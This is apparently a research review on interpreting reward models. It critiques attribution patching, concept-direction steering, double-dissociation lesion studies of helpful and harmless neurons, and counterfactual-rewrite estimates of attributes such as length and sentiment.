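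A gradient can miss a backup that is not yet active. In the toy model, u3 is exactly at the point where it would switch on. Software normally takes the gradient of max(0, x) at that point to be 0, so attribution patching predicts that noising u1 will lower the reward by 2, but noising u1 actually leaves the reward unchanged.

Agreement also depends on whether attribution assumes the same replacement that the intervention makes. *FlyHack* (2026) tested this on a network whose connections follow the wiring of a fly's visual system. It compared attribution with the measured effect of replacing each individual connection's signal with zero, an average or its value on another input. Attribution predicted the effects better when it assumed the same replacement as the intervention. It ranked the most important connections highly whichever replacement it assumed, but the sizes of its scores were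 meaningful only when the replacements matched.

The low correlations in Skywork and ArmoRM are therefore evidence only that direct attribution poorly predicts the results of one type of patching. Other attribution methods may still predict interventions on reward models. Running attribution patching on the same pairs would show how much of the gap comes from leaving out indirect effects.

Nadaf recommends attribution for exploration and patching for causal claims. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) also favours patching, in a study of networks that find formulas to fit data. Direct attribution selected more components than the task needed and had no principled cut-off.

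But a component can have a large total effect without making the decision a researcher wants to locate. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) looked for the attention heads that resolve contradictions between examples in a prompt. Patching clean activity into an earlier head that detects the contradiction removes it before it reaches the heads that resolve it. The earlier head therefore shows a large effect even though it doesn't resolve the contradiction, so the paper used direct attribution instead. In a reward model, direct attribution identifies the components that contribute directly to the final score, while patching identifies the components the score depends on. Components that read the question and parse the response are essential to scoring, but they may have no part in deciding what counts as a good answer.

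### Do concept directions give independent evidence?

Nadaf also tested whether named concepts affect the reward, in an experiment that appears to combine attribution and intervention. For each of six concepts, he collected pairs of responses, one a positive example and the other a negative one, such as a confident answer and a less confident one. He averaged the differences between their internal states and scaled the result to length 1 to get a concept direction v. He measured the cosine between v and the reward direction, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. He then multiplied v by amounts α from −2 to 2, added the result to the state at the last token, and measured how steeply the reward rose with α. The last column of the table shows this slope divided by the cosine for Skywork.

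| Concept | Cosine | Slope | Slope / cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

Nadaf calls the slope "causal" and takes the straight lines as a strong signal that the model represents agreement as a linear direction. But his software by default extracts the direction at the final layer and adds it back there, and he mentions no other setting for this experiment. At the final layer, only the normalisation and the reward layer remain. Ignoring the gains, the change in reward is then approximately

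α × (w · v) / s = α × cosine × |w| / s

where |w| is the length of the reward direction and s is the size of the state. The last factor, |w| / s, is nearly the same for every concept, so the slope has to be proportional to the cosine. The response has to be a straight line too, as long as the added vector is small compared with the state.

The near-constant ratio in the table is what this formula predicts. Any other direction with a cosine of 0.34, including one with no meaning, should also give a slope of about 1. The slope therefore adds almost nothing to the cosine, although adding the vector really is an intervention. (The constant ratio also suggests that the gains make little difference along these six directions, and so perhaps little difference to the attributions.)

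The cosines contain information. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.016 with the reward direction, positive or negative, and the smallest value in the table is 15 times that. But at the final layer, a positive cosine mostly means that the positive examples scored higher than the negative ones, which can be measured from the rewards alone.

It is also doubtful that the directions isolate the concepts they are named after. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet both have positive cosines of nearly the same size. If the two directions captured only how certain a response sounds, one should raise the reward and the other should lower it. The positive examples in both sets may have been better answers overall, which would give all six directions a shared quality component. In Skywork, the directions that Nadaf computed separately for four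 quality dimensions were also similar to one another, with cosines between 0.534 and 0.917.

Adding the verbosity, confidence or agreement direction raised Skywork's reward, but Nadaf's tests with edited text found the opposite effect. On average, Skywork gave lower rewards to versions of a response that were longer, more confident or flattered the user by agreeing with a false claim. For agreement, Nadaf suggests that the model rewards agreeing with what is correct and penalises flattery. That may be right, but the same data would also fit a direction that mainly captures quality.

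Nadaf used too few edited texts to settle the matter, with three pairs for length and two each for confidence and flattery. He reports the results as Cohen's d, which is the average change in reward divided by its standard deviation across pairs. For flattery, d was −5.82 in Skywork and −11.92 in ArmoRM. Two pairs can easily produce values this extreme. Changes of −3 and −4, for example, have an average of −3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so d is −4.9. Repetition had only one pair, so there was no variation to divide by and the result was infinite. Nadaf describes these pairs as diagnostic and recommends at least 30 per attribute.

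In ArmoRM, the cosines ranged from −0.052 to 0.080, and the ratio of slope to cosine varied by a factor of about two. Nadaf computed the cosines with the average of the 19 output directions, and the gate's weighting may explain why the ratio is less constant. The slopes are therefore slightly more informative for ArmoRM, but verbosity was the only concept with a negative cosine and the only one with a negative slope.

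Adding the direction at an earlier layer would be a better test. The later layers would then determine how it changes the reward, so the slope could differ from what the cosine predicts. A researcher could extract a confidence direction at layer 12 from pairs that differ only in words such as "perhaps" and "certainly", add it at that layer, and compare the slope with the slopes for random directions of the same length.

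## Can a double dissociation show that a reward model has two separate criteria?

Altering one component cannot settle whether a reward model judges helpfulness and harmlessness separately, because that is a claim about two processes. Neuropsychologists test such claims by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part of the brain impairs task 1 more than task 2 and damage to another part does the reverse. In June 2026 Tanwar and Atanasova reported a similar pattern in reward models. Much of that pattern would also appear if each lesion pushed the models towards guessing.

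### Why one dissociation is weak evidence

*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) retraces an argument that the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber made in 1955. Damage to both temporal lobes makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. If the damage leaves the sense of touch intact, the temporal lobes may serve sight and not touch, or they may serve both, with sight suffering first because it demands more of them. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) compares the second possibility to a bad knee, which may stop someone from running but not from walking, although walking needs the knee too.

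Teuber therefore asked for a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who has the reverse problem. If that patient struggles with touch but not sight, sight can't simply be the more demanding task.

Two patients with memory problems show how much the second case can add. After surgery on his temporal lobes, HM could still repeat six digits in order, but he could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the dominant theory of the 1960s, in which information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. HM might have lost only the extra machinery that long-term memory needs. Then the neuropsychologists Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described KF, who had a head injury. When he heard two digits, he could recall only the first, yet he learned new pairs of words normally. The theory could not explain KF's case, and opinion shifted towards the view that there is a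 second route into long-term memory.

Shallice later showed that if a double dissociation is defined carelessly, differences in task difficulty can still explain it. Suppose a single system does both tasks, and damage reduces its resources. Performance on task 1 withstands moderate damage and then collapses, while performance on task 2 declines steadily.

| | Resources left | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
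| Healthy person | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Patient A | 60% | 95 | 60 |
| Patient B | 20% | 10 | 20 |

For a double dissociation, Shallice compares the patients with each other on each task. Patient A must beat patient B on task 1, and B must beat A on task 2. A single system can't produce that crossover if damage never improves performance, because the patient with more resources left will do at least as well on every task. Comparing each patient's own scores isn't enough, because A can do better on task 1 than on task 2, and B the reverse, even when B is worse than A at both.

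### Double dissociations in a network without modules

The crossover rules out one alternative explanation, but others remain. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) examined a small neural network that pronounced written words through their meanings. It had no separate components for concrete words, such as "bed", and abstract ones, such as "loss". Yet some lesions hurt its performance more on abstract words, and others more on concrete words.

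*Commentary on Thomas* explains how this can happen. The concrete words had more features of meaning, so they got more help from the recurrent connections among the units for meaning. Abstract words depended more on the feed-forward connections from spelling to meaning. Damage to the recurrent connections therefore tended to hurt concrete words more, and damage to the feed-forward connections tended to hurt abstract words more, though both kinds of word used both sets of connections.

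Random damage to one set of connections could also produce either deficit, depending on which connections were removed. Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network with 80 words. They trained it ten times, made ten copies of each trained network, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections between spelling and meaning usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies had the opposite deficit. Damage to the recurrent connections disproportionately hurt only concrete words, so even this simple network had developed some division of labour.

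In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett attribute such cases to chance. If many random lesions hurt two tasks by varying amounts, a few will hurt the first task much more than the second and a few will do the reverse, forming the two tails of a bell curve. Neuropsychologists are especially likely to be misled by this because they often study single patients chosen for being unusual. Researchers who study networks can repeat a lesion on many copies and average the results.

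The inference can also fail when a system does have separate modules. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system made of modules, and argues that double dissociations in such a system will typically not reveal what the modules are.

### Assumptions about how performance changes

Dunn and Kirsner (2003) objected in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* that the logic relies on assumptions that double dissociations cannot test. One is that each task depends on only one of the processes. Another, which matters most for reward models, concerns the direction in which performance changes.

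Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, set this out formally. Let p be how well a single process is working, and let performance on the two tasks be

t₁ = g₁(p)

t₂ = g₂(p)

If t₁ and t₂ both rise with p, anything that lowers one score lowers the other or leaves it unchanged, so a crossover rules out the single process. But if t₁ rises with p while t₂ falls, every change in p produces a crossover.

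Reward models are often tested on tasks of this second kind. Let p be how strongly a model prefers refusals to compliant answers. Raising p improves the model's score on requests where refusing is correct and lowers it on requests where complying is correct. If one set of neurons raises p and another lowers it, the two sets would give a perfect crossover even though the model has only one criterion.

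Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stronger test in 1988, which they called a reversed association. It requires one change that moves both scores in the same direction and another that moves them in opposite directions. A single process cannot produce both results if each score only rises or only falls as p increases. Kadlec and van Rooij show, however, that the two processes need not be independent. Suppose one task's score is p₁ + p₂, and p₂ always equals −p₁². The score is 0 when p₁ is 0, 0.25 when p₁ is 0.5, and 0 again when p₁ is 1. If the other task's score rises with p₁, both scores rise at first, and then the first score falls while the other keeps rising, even though p₁ completely determines p₂.

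### What defenders reply

Davies accepts that a double dissociation proves nothing by logic alone, but points out that the same is true of all evidence for scientific theories. He describes the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Some people already held a one-route theory and others a two-route theory. KF's memory was hard to explain with one route and easy to explain with two, so it was evidence for the two-route theory, though not proof.

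On this view, a single dissociation can be valuable too. Nick Chater, a critic of double dissociation as a general principle, gives the example of phonological dyslexia, in which people can still read real words but struggle with invented ones. This pattern is hard to explain with some network models of reading, even without a second patient who shows the opposite pattern.

The argument needs background assumptions, and Davies lists several that neuropsychologists make. One is that healthy people share the same mental architecture, so two patients can count as damaged versions of one system. Another is that damage removes parts without adding new ones or reorganising the rest. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) disputes that a dissociation shows separate modules, partly because a damaged brain may reorganise to compensate. In a network, a researcher can guarantee the first assumption by making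 each lesion in a separate copy of the same model.

### Helpful and harmless neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models on hh-rlhf, a dataset with one part about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. They started with six small language models, ranging from about 120 million to 1.7 billion parameters. From each, they trained a helpful, a harmless and a mixed reward model, with three random seeds for each kind.

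They then computed each MLP neuron's average activity on the data for the model's own objective and picked the most active 10%. They called these "harmless neurons" in the harmless models and "helpful neurons" in the helpful models. They set the chosen neurons to zero and tested each model on 8 harmlessness tasks and 17 helpfulness tasks. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

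| Neurons set to zero | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless neurons, in the harmless models | −12.9 | +1.1 |
| Helpful neurons, in the helpful models | +5.5 | −7.3 |

Each lesion hurt performance on the tasks that matched the model's training and slightly improved it on the others. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the lesioned neurons are essential for the objective the model was trained on and inhibit the opposing one.

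These results violate two assumptions behind a double dissociation. First, the lesioned models had different training, so the two "patients" did not start out alike. With their harmless neurons removed, the harmless models still averaged 58% on the harmlessness tasks, while the helpful models averaged 36% with their helpful neurons removed. Under Shallice's comparison between patients, the harmless models should have scored lower. Second, damage often improved performance, and Shallice's argument holds only if it never does.

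### Scores that drift towards chance

The improvements seem less puzzling when compared with the scores from before the lesions. The five tasks below each offer two responses, so guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Harmless models, before and after | Helpful models, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse offensive requests | 99.0 → 71.6 | 18.7 → 35.1 |
| XSTest, should refuse | 98.7 → 71.2 | 11.5 → 27.5 |
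| XSTest, should respond | 5.8 → 32.8 | 91.4 → 70.1 |
| AlpacaEval, easy | 17.8 → 35.4 | 87.4 → 69.0 |
| LLMBar, similar prompts | 74.3 → 62.3 | 23.5 → 31.1 |

XSTest contains dangerous requests and innocent ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The harmless models scored far above chance on the dangerous requests and far below it on the innocent ones, and the helpful models did the opposite. Every score in the table then moved towards 50%.

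Nonspecific damage would also lower one score and raise the other. Suppose a model scores refusals an average of 2 higher than compliant answers, whatever the request, and that this difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The model is right on 97.7% of the requests it should refuse and 2.3% of those it should answer. If a lesion adds unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 3, the combined standard deviation is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16, and the scores become 73.6% and 26.4%. The first falls by about 24 points and the second rises by the same amount, although the lesion has not changed the average preference for refusals. The observed changes on XSTest were similar, with a fall of 27.49 points and a rise of 27.07.

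In the five tasks from RewardBench 2, the model picks the best of four responses, so chance is 25%. Accounting for this, 44 of the 50 average scores moved closer to chance, including all 16 on the harmlessness tasks. The other six changed by at most 6 points.

A fairer measure of selectivity is therefore how much of a score's distance from chance remains after the lesion. For each kind of task, the table shows the total distance across all tasks after the lesion as a share of the total before it.

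| Neurons set to zero | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless neurons, in the harmless models | 42% | 50% |
| Helpful neurons, in the helpful models | 58% | 44% |

A small crossover remains, since each lesion did slightly more damage to the tasks that match its neurons. But the harmless neurons now look nearly as important for the helpfulness tasks as for the harmlessness tasks. They had seemed irrelevant to helpfulness only because the harmless models began above chance on some of those tasks and below it on others, so the changes cancelled in the average. The remaining differences, of 8 and 14 points, may not mean much, because they come from models with different training and distance from chance is only a rough measure of damage.

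The lesions were also severe. On test pairs of the kind they had trained on, the harmless versions of the largest SmolLM2 model got 73.8% right before the lesion and 52.3% after it, and those of GPT-2 medium fell from 72.0% to 52.5%. When a lesion leaves a model close to guessing, we can learn little about which of its abilities depended on the missing neurons. In GPT-2 large, the lesions changed hardly anything. The replacement value also mattered. Accuracy in the harmless GPT-2 large models fell from 72.1% to 68.0% when the researchers replaced the neurons' values with zeros, but rose to 79.4% when they used each neuron's mean. They preferred zeros because the results with means varied much more between training runs.

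In an appendix, Tanwar and Atanasova compared their chosen neurons, the most active ones, with random ones. Removing the chosen neurons consistently did more damage than removing the same number at random. But they tested each model only on pairs from its own training objective, so the control doesn't show whether the chosen neurons matter more for harmlessness than for helpfulness.

Simple noise does not explain one result in GPT-2 medium, where removing the harmless neurons lowered the score on dangerous XSTest requests from 99.6% to 39.4% and raised it on innocent ones from 6.0% to 70.9%. Noise pulls scores towards 50% but not past it, so these models had come to prefer compliant answers. The neurons may have supported a preference for refusals that masked an opposite preference. Or setting them to zero may have introduced a new bias, for instance towards longer responses, since compliant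 answers are usually longer than refusals.

### Both lesions in one model

Tanwar and Atanasova ran a better test later in the same paper. They sorted the neurons into those on both lists, those only on the harmless list and those only on the helpful list. They then removed each group from the mixed models, which had trained on both objectives, so both lesions were in the same network. Before any removal, the mixed models averaged 61.04% on the harmlessness tasks and 50.47% on the helpfulness tasks.

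| Neurons removed | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Those only on the harmless list | −1.18 | −0.76 |
| Those only on the helpful list | 0.00 | −0.83 |
| Those on both lists (shared) | −10.00 | −4.40 |

The first two rows meet Shallice's condition in form. The harmless-only lesion did more damage on the harmlessness tasks, and the helpful-only lesion did more on the helpfulness tasks. But the second difference is 0.07 points, far too small to count as evidence.

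The averages combine harmlessness tasks that reward refusing with others that reward answering. When the researchers removed the harmless-only neurons, accuracy fell by between 3.8 and 5.9 points on all five tasks that reward refusing, but rose by 6.2 and 9.7 points on the two that reward answering. Four of these seven scores moved away from 50%. For example, the mixed models' accuracy on innocent XSTest requests rose from 62.3% to 68.5%. Added noise would have lowered that score, so removing these neurons seems to have weakened a preference for refusals. Removing the helpful-only neurons mostly had the opposite effect, but only by a point or two.

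The two halves of XSTest also provide the reversed association that Dunn and Kirsner asked for.

| Neurons removed | Should refuse (87.3% before) | Should respond (62.3% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −25.5 | −5.8 |
| Harmless only | −5.0 | +6.2 |

Removing the shared neurons lowered both scores, while removing the harmless-only neurons lowered one and raised the other. A single quantity cannot easily explain both results, but two quantities could do so without being two separate criteria. Removing the harmless-only neurons could weaken a preference for refusals, while removing the shared neurons could mostly make the rewards noisier.

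A firmer conclusion would require the researchers to remove equal numbers of random neurons from the mixed models and report how those models changed on each task. The three groups also differ in size. The two lists overlap by about 50% (the number of neurons on both divided by the number on either). If each list has 100 neurons, about 67 are on both and 33 are unique to each list, so the shared lesion is twice as large as either of the others. Size alone would not make its effect on the harmlessness tasks more than eight times as large, unless damage grows faster than the number of neurons removed.

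### Do the shared neurons hold two conflicting signals?

Tanwar and Atanasova drew their main conclusion from the shared neurons. They copied these neurons' activity into the mixed model, first from a helpful model and then from a harmless one. The two patches should change the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction if the neurons encode something both objectives need, and in opposite directions if they encode conflicting information. Each task scored +1 if the patches changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

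| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.500 | −0.039 |
| Random, as a control for shared | 0.375 | 0.088 |
| On one list only | 0.375 | 0.029 |
| Random, as a control for one list only | 0.000 | 0.019 |

The patches clearly opposed each other on the harmlessness tasks, where the random control agreed more often than not. On the helpfulness tasks, all four scores were close to zero. The measure also ignores size, so a 0.1-point change counts as much as a 30-point change.

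The opposition on the harmlessness tasks is evidence that the shared neurons carry something related to the objective, but it does not show that they carry two separate signals. Helpful and harmless models prefer opposite responses to these prompts, so a single signal for "refuse" or "comply" would be high in one kind of model and low in the other. Copying that signal from each kind into the mixed model would also push the scores in opposite directions.

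### Lesions in language models

Tanwar and Atanasova removed 10% of MLP neurons. Similar experiments on language models, often with better controls, suggest that this was too many. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested how removing units affects a language model's judgements of grammar. Removing the 0.5% of units that responded most to grammar lowered accuracy by 5.34 points, compared with 0.97 for random units. With 5% of units removed, the falls were 15.17 and 12.72 points. The chosen units did over five times as much damage as random ones in the small lesion, but only about 1.2 times as much in the large one.

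The choice of neurons is a further problem. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, criticise an earlier study that looked for a "language network" by picking the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of non-words. Some neurons in language models are up to 20 times as active as others in the same layer, so a method that compares sizes of activity tends to pick them whatever the task. Even storing these neurons' values imprecisely makes models perform disastrously, so the damage from setting them to zero may come from removing outliers that every task needs.

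The same could be true of neurons picked for high average activity on harmlessness data. It would help explain why so many neurons were on both of Tanwar and Atanasova's lists, although random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer also overlapped by 30%. It would also fit their finding that the lesions did less damage when they instead chose the neurons whose activity had changed most during reward training. A neuron that was always highly active would rank lower on that list.

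Hanna and colleagues avoid the problem by looking for circuits, which are small sets of connections that can still do a task when the researcher replaces the activity everywhere else with activity from other inputs. They compared circuits for five tasks about the form of language, such as verb agreement, and five about its use, such as recalling capital cities. The circuits hardly overlapped, and two form circuits shared only slightly more connections than a form circuit and a use circuit did, so shared connections showed little division between form and use. Performance on other tasks showed a clearer division in the same models. Form circuits did better on other form tasks than on use tasks, and use circuits did better on other use tasks than on form tasks.

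Another safeguard is to compare only lesions that are matched in size and location. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set between 25% and 100% of the weights in one matrix to zero and scored the output for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. They compared attention lesions with MLP lesions only in the same model, at the same layer and with the same share of weights removed. The two kinds of lesion produced at least one symptom in similar shares of responses (56.8% and 59.4%), but the symptoms differed. MLP damage led to more vague and off-topic text, and attention damage to more problems with fluency and word sounds. The contrast remained when the researchers matched lesions by their total number of symptoms, so severity alone doesn't explain it. They still treat each symptom profile as the result of a stress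 test, not as a description of what the component normally does.

*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also compared targeted lesions of several sizes with random lesions of equal size. The targeted lesions caused a more systematic, aphasia-like decline than the random ones. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) spread its lesions across layers so that damage to one critical layer could not explain the results.

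A lesion can score well for the intended symptom and still mislead. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that human experts judged the output of earlier lesion methods to be "model scrambles", such as endless repetition, rather than aphasia. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two apart, then searched for attention heads whose removal led it to classify the output as a chosen type of aphasia. They succeeded in 38 of 42 attempts. However, searching many lesions for one that produces a given deficit is like picking patients from the tail of a bell curve. The sets of heads for different types of aphasia also overlapped heavily.

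The closest result to a clean double dissociation comes from *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), which tested 17 language models. The researchers removed neurons important for Chinese or for English and measured the loss on 44 sentences in each language. They then calculated the interaction by adding up the extra harm each removal did to its own language. The interaction was positive in all 17 models, but it can be positive even when only one of the removals does extra harm to its own language. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, while the effect of removing the English neurons was statistically uncertain in some. Which language looked separable, and how clearly, also depended on how the researchers measured a neuron's importance.

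### A design for reward models

A convincing double dissociation in a reward model would need at least the following.

- Both lesions are in the same trained model, and the result recurs in other training runs.
- Random lesions do as much general damage as the targeted ones. Matching the number of neurons isn't enough if the chosen neurons are unusually active.
- The researcher reports reward differences as well as accuracy.
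- The lesions come in several sizes, starting with ones that leave the model mostly intact.

Reward differences can separate explanations that predict the same accuracy. Suppose a model scores a refusal 2 points higher than a compliant answer, and this gap grows by 1 if the request is harmful and shrinks by 1 if it is harmless. It also scores a correct answer 2 points higher than an incorrect one.

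| What the lesion does | Refusal minus compliance, harmful request | Refusal minus compliance, innocent request | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Halves every reward | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Adds noise | 3 on average | 1 on average | 2 on average |
| Removes the preference for refusals | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Removes sensitivity to harm | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Removes sensitivity to correctness | 3 | 1 | 0 |

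Halving every reward changes no ranking, so it doesn't affect accuracy. Adding noise lowers accuracy but doesn't change the average rewards. Removing the preference for refusals and removing sensitivity to harm both shrink the gap on harmful requests, so the two can be distinguished only on innocent requests. The harmless models in Tanwar and Atanasova's study probably had little sensitivity to harm in the first place. They averaged 52% across the two halves of XSTest, as a model would if it preferred refusals regardless of the request.

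The second criterion in the test should be something that can vary separately from refusal, such as correctness, because refusing and complying are opposite ends of one scale. To check whether the severity of the damage explains the results, the researcher removes more and more random neurons and plots the refusal gap on harmful requests against the correctness gap. Suppose random damage that reduces the refusal gap from 3 to 2 also reduces the correctness gap from 2 to 1.3. A targeted lesion that reduces the refusal gap to 2 but leaves the correctness gap at 2 lies well off that curve. A second lesion that reduces the correctness gap to 1.3 but leaves the refusal gap at 3 lies off it on the other side. General damage of any severity would not produce both points.

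## How can a component be tied to a named criterion such as length or correctness?

To tie a component to a criterion such as length or correctness, a researcher has to both alter the component and edit responses. Altering the component can show that it affects the reward, but not which attribute it responds to. If the researcher only edits responses, the results can show that an attribute matters, but the part of the network responsible remains unknown.

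### The effect of one attribute

The easiest way to estimate the effect of length is to average the rewards of long responses and subtract the average for short ones. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) calls this the naive estimator. It measures a correlation in the data. If negative film reviews contain more typos than positive ones, the naive estimate for sentiment will include the effect of typos on reward, even for a model that ignores sentiment.

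What they want instead is the average treatment effect. For an attribute that a response either has (1) or lacks (0), this is

average treatment effect = average of [r(x, y(1)) − r(x, y(0))]

where y(1) and y(0) are versions of a response to prompt x that differ only in that attribute. A dataset normally contains just one of the two versions, so someone has to write the other. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o, telling it, for example, to make an answer longer and change nothing else.

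GPT-4o changes more than the target attribute. It nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction, so comparing an original with its rewrite measures the attribute's effect plus the effect of the corrections. RATE therefore has GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite to restore the attribute's original value, then compares the two rewrites. In one example, the original is a film review that begins "It wsa great to see smoe", and the attribute is whether the review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect the reward.

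| Version | First letter | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Vowel | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | Consonant | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Vowel | No | −5.6 |

The original scores 2.0 lower than the first rewrite, which makes it look as if starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. The two rewrites have the same score, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero.

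To test this on many reviews, Reber and colleagues added typos only to those that started with a vowel, then scored the reviews with FsfairX. As they added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. In a second test, they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and increased the correlation between length and positive sentiment. The naive estimate changed greatly, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly, and the double-rewrite estimate again stayed near zero.

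Reber and colleagues then tested leading reward models, including FsfairX and ArmoRM, and found that the naive estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates. They suggest that the well-known length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

Their appendix lists ArmoRM's rewards for eight randomly chosen answers that GPT-4o lengthened or shortened, then rewrote again to reverse the change. The average length effect is 0.019 when the first rewrite is compared with the original, and 0.002 when it is compared with the second rewrite. Eight answers are too few for an estimate, but they show where the difference comes from. One original has no capital letters at the start of its sentences. Its longer rewrite scores 0.038 more than the original, but only 0.007 more than the second, shorter rewrite.

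This finding also affects how to interpret the result from Shinoda and colleagues, who fixed neurons that track style at their median values. FsfairX favoured the longer response in nearly the same share of pairs before and after, but that share doesn't separate the effect of length from the effects of attributes that accompany it. If those attributes account for most of the share, a component could be responsible for the whole effect of length itself, and fixing it would still barely change the share.

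### When rewriting errors don't cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second is that the reward is a sum of two parts:

reward = f(attribute, whatever the rewriter never changes) + g(whatever it may change)

Under the first assumption, g has the same average in both rewrites, so it cancels and leaves f(1) − f(0). The paper describes these conditions as sufficient but doesn't claim that they always hold.

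The first assumption fails if rewriting in one direction introduces more errors than rewriting in the other. Suppose extra length adds 0.5 to the reward and each factual error subtracts 1. If GPT-4o's long versions contain 0.3 errors on average and its short versions contain 0.1, the estimated length effect is 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.3, and scoring more responses would not bring it closer to 0.5.

The appendix contains a likely case of the same problem. GPT-4o made a response about a criminal justice degree more negative by changing "able to" to "unable to" in its description of the degree. ArmoRM's reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o changed the response back. The double-rewrite estimate of sentiment's effect is the difference between the two rewrites, 0.070. But the first rewrite may also have made the response false, and the second would then have corrected it,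 so the estimate may include an effect of correctness.

Errors may also build up with each rewrite. If every pass through GPT-4o adds polish that raises the reward by 0.2, the version rewritten twice scores 0.2 too high relative to the version rewritten once. The twice-rewritten version is the long one when the original was long and the short one when the original was short, so the estimated effect of length is 0.2 too high for long originals and 0.2 too low for short ones. These biases cancel only if the dataset has equal numbers of long and short originals.

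The second assumption fails if the attribute interacts with something the rewriter changes. Suppose length adds 1.0 to the reward of clean text but only 0.2 to the reward of text with typos, and half of the responses have typos. The average effect of length is 0.6, but the double rewrite gives an estimate of 1.0 because GPT-4o has removed the typos from both versions.

Researchers can check whether the rewriting errors cancel by repeating the measurement on subsets of the data in which the attribute is more or less correlated with others, as Reber and colleagues did. If the errors cancel, the estimate should stay the same across subsets. Reber and colleagues also recommend reading the rewrites. When they asked GPT-4o to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it produced phrases such as "frustratingly square".

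Some attributes can be changed without a rewriter. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changed only the demographic group mentioned in the prompt and left the response unchanged. On average, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gave the same response a higher reward when the prompt mentioned a white or male person.

### Removing or swapping the question

A cruder approach is to remove part of the input. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied reward models for mathematics that learned from labels of correct and incorrect solutions, not from preference pairs. In one experiment, a small language model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters picked the one it scored highest. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four benchmarks.

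| What the reward model read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no reward model) | 24.8 |
| The question and the full solution | 35.2 |
| The solution without the question | 32.2 |
| The question and the second half of the solution | 32.2 |
| The question and the first half of the solution | 32.6 |
| The solution with a question from another problem | 24.0 |

The reward model still provided about 70% of its usual benefit without the question, but none with the wrong question. Changing the numbers in the question also altered the rewards more than removing the question did. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models' scores depend mostly on whether a solution is coherent, and that understanding the problem matters less than people had assumed.

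The small effect of removing the question is ambiguous in the same way as a null result from an ablation. A worked solution usually repeats the numbers and restates what the problem asks for, so the reward model may be able to reconstruct the question from the solution. The large effect of a mismatched question shows that the model uses the question when it is present.

The other half of the conclusion is also doubtful. If someone changes the numbers in a question, the old solution is no longer correct, so a model that judged correctness perfectly would also give that solution a lower score. To separate consistency from correctness, a test needs a solution that uses the right numbers and reads smoothly but contains an arithmetic mistake.

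### Edits that reverse a preference

Average effects can hide what happened in a particular comparison. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) start from one preference pair and look for edits that reverse the model's choice. GPT-4o picks out the words relevant to an attribute, such as harmlessness or verbosity, then edits them to make the preferred response worse or the other one better. Repeating this for 15 attributes gives 15 edited versions of each response. An edit that reverses the preference is a counterfactual, and one that leaves it unchanged is a semifactual.

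They applied this to three small reward models, of 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, and counted how often editing each attribute reversed the preference. One of the three was trained on harmlessness data. On pairs from that dataset, its preferred responses lost most often after edits to harmlessness, sensitivity, neutrality or whether the response avoided answering. The attributes ranked differently for the other two models. This difference matches a known difference in training, which is good evidence that the method detects something real.

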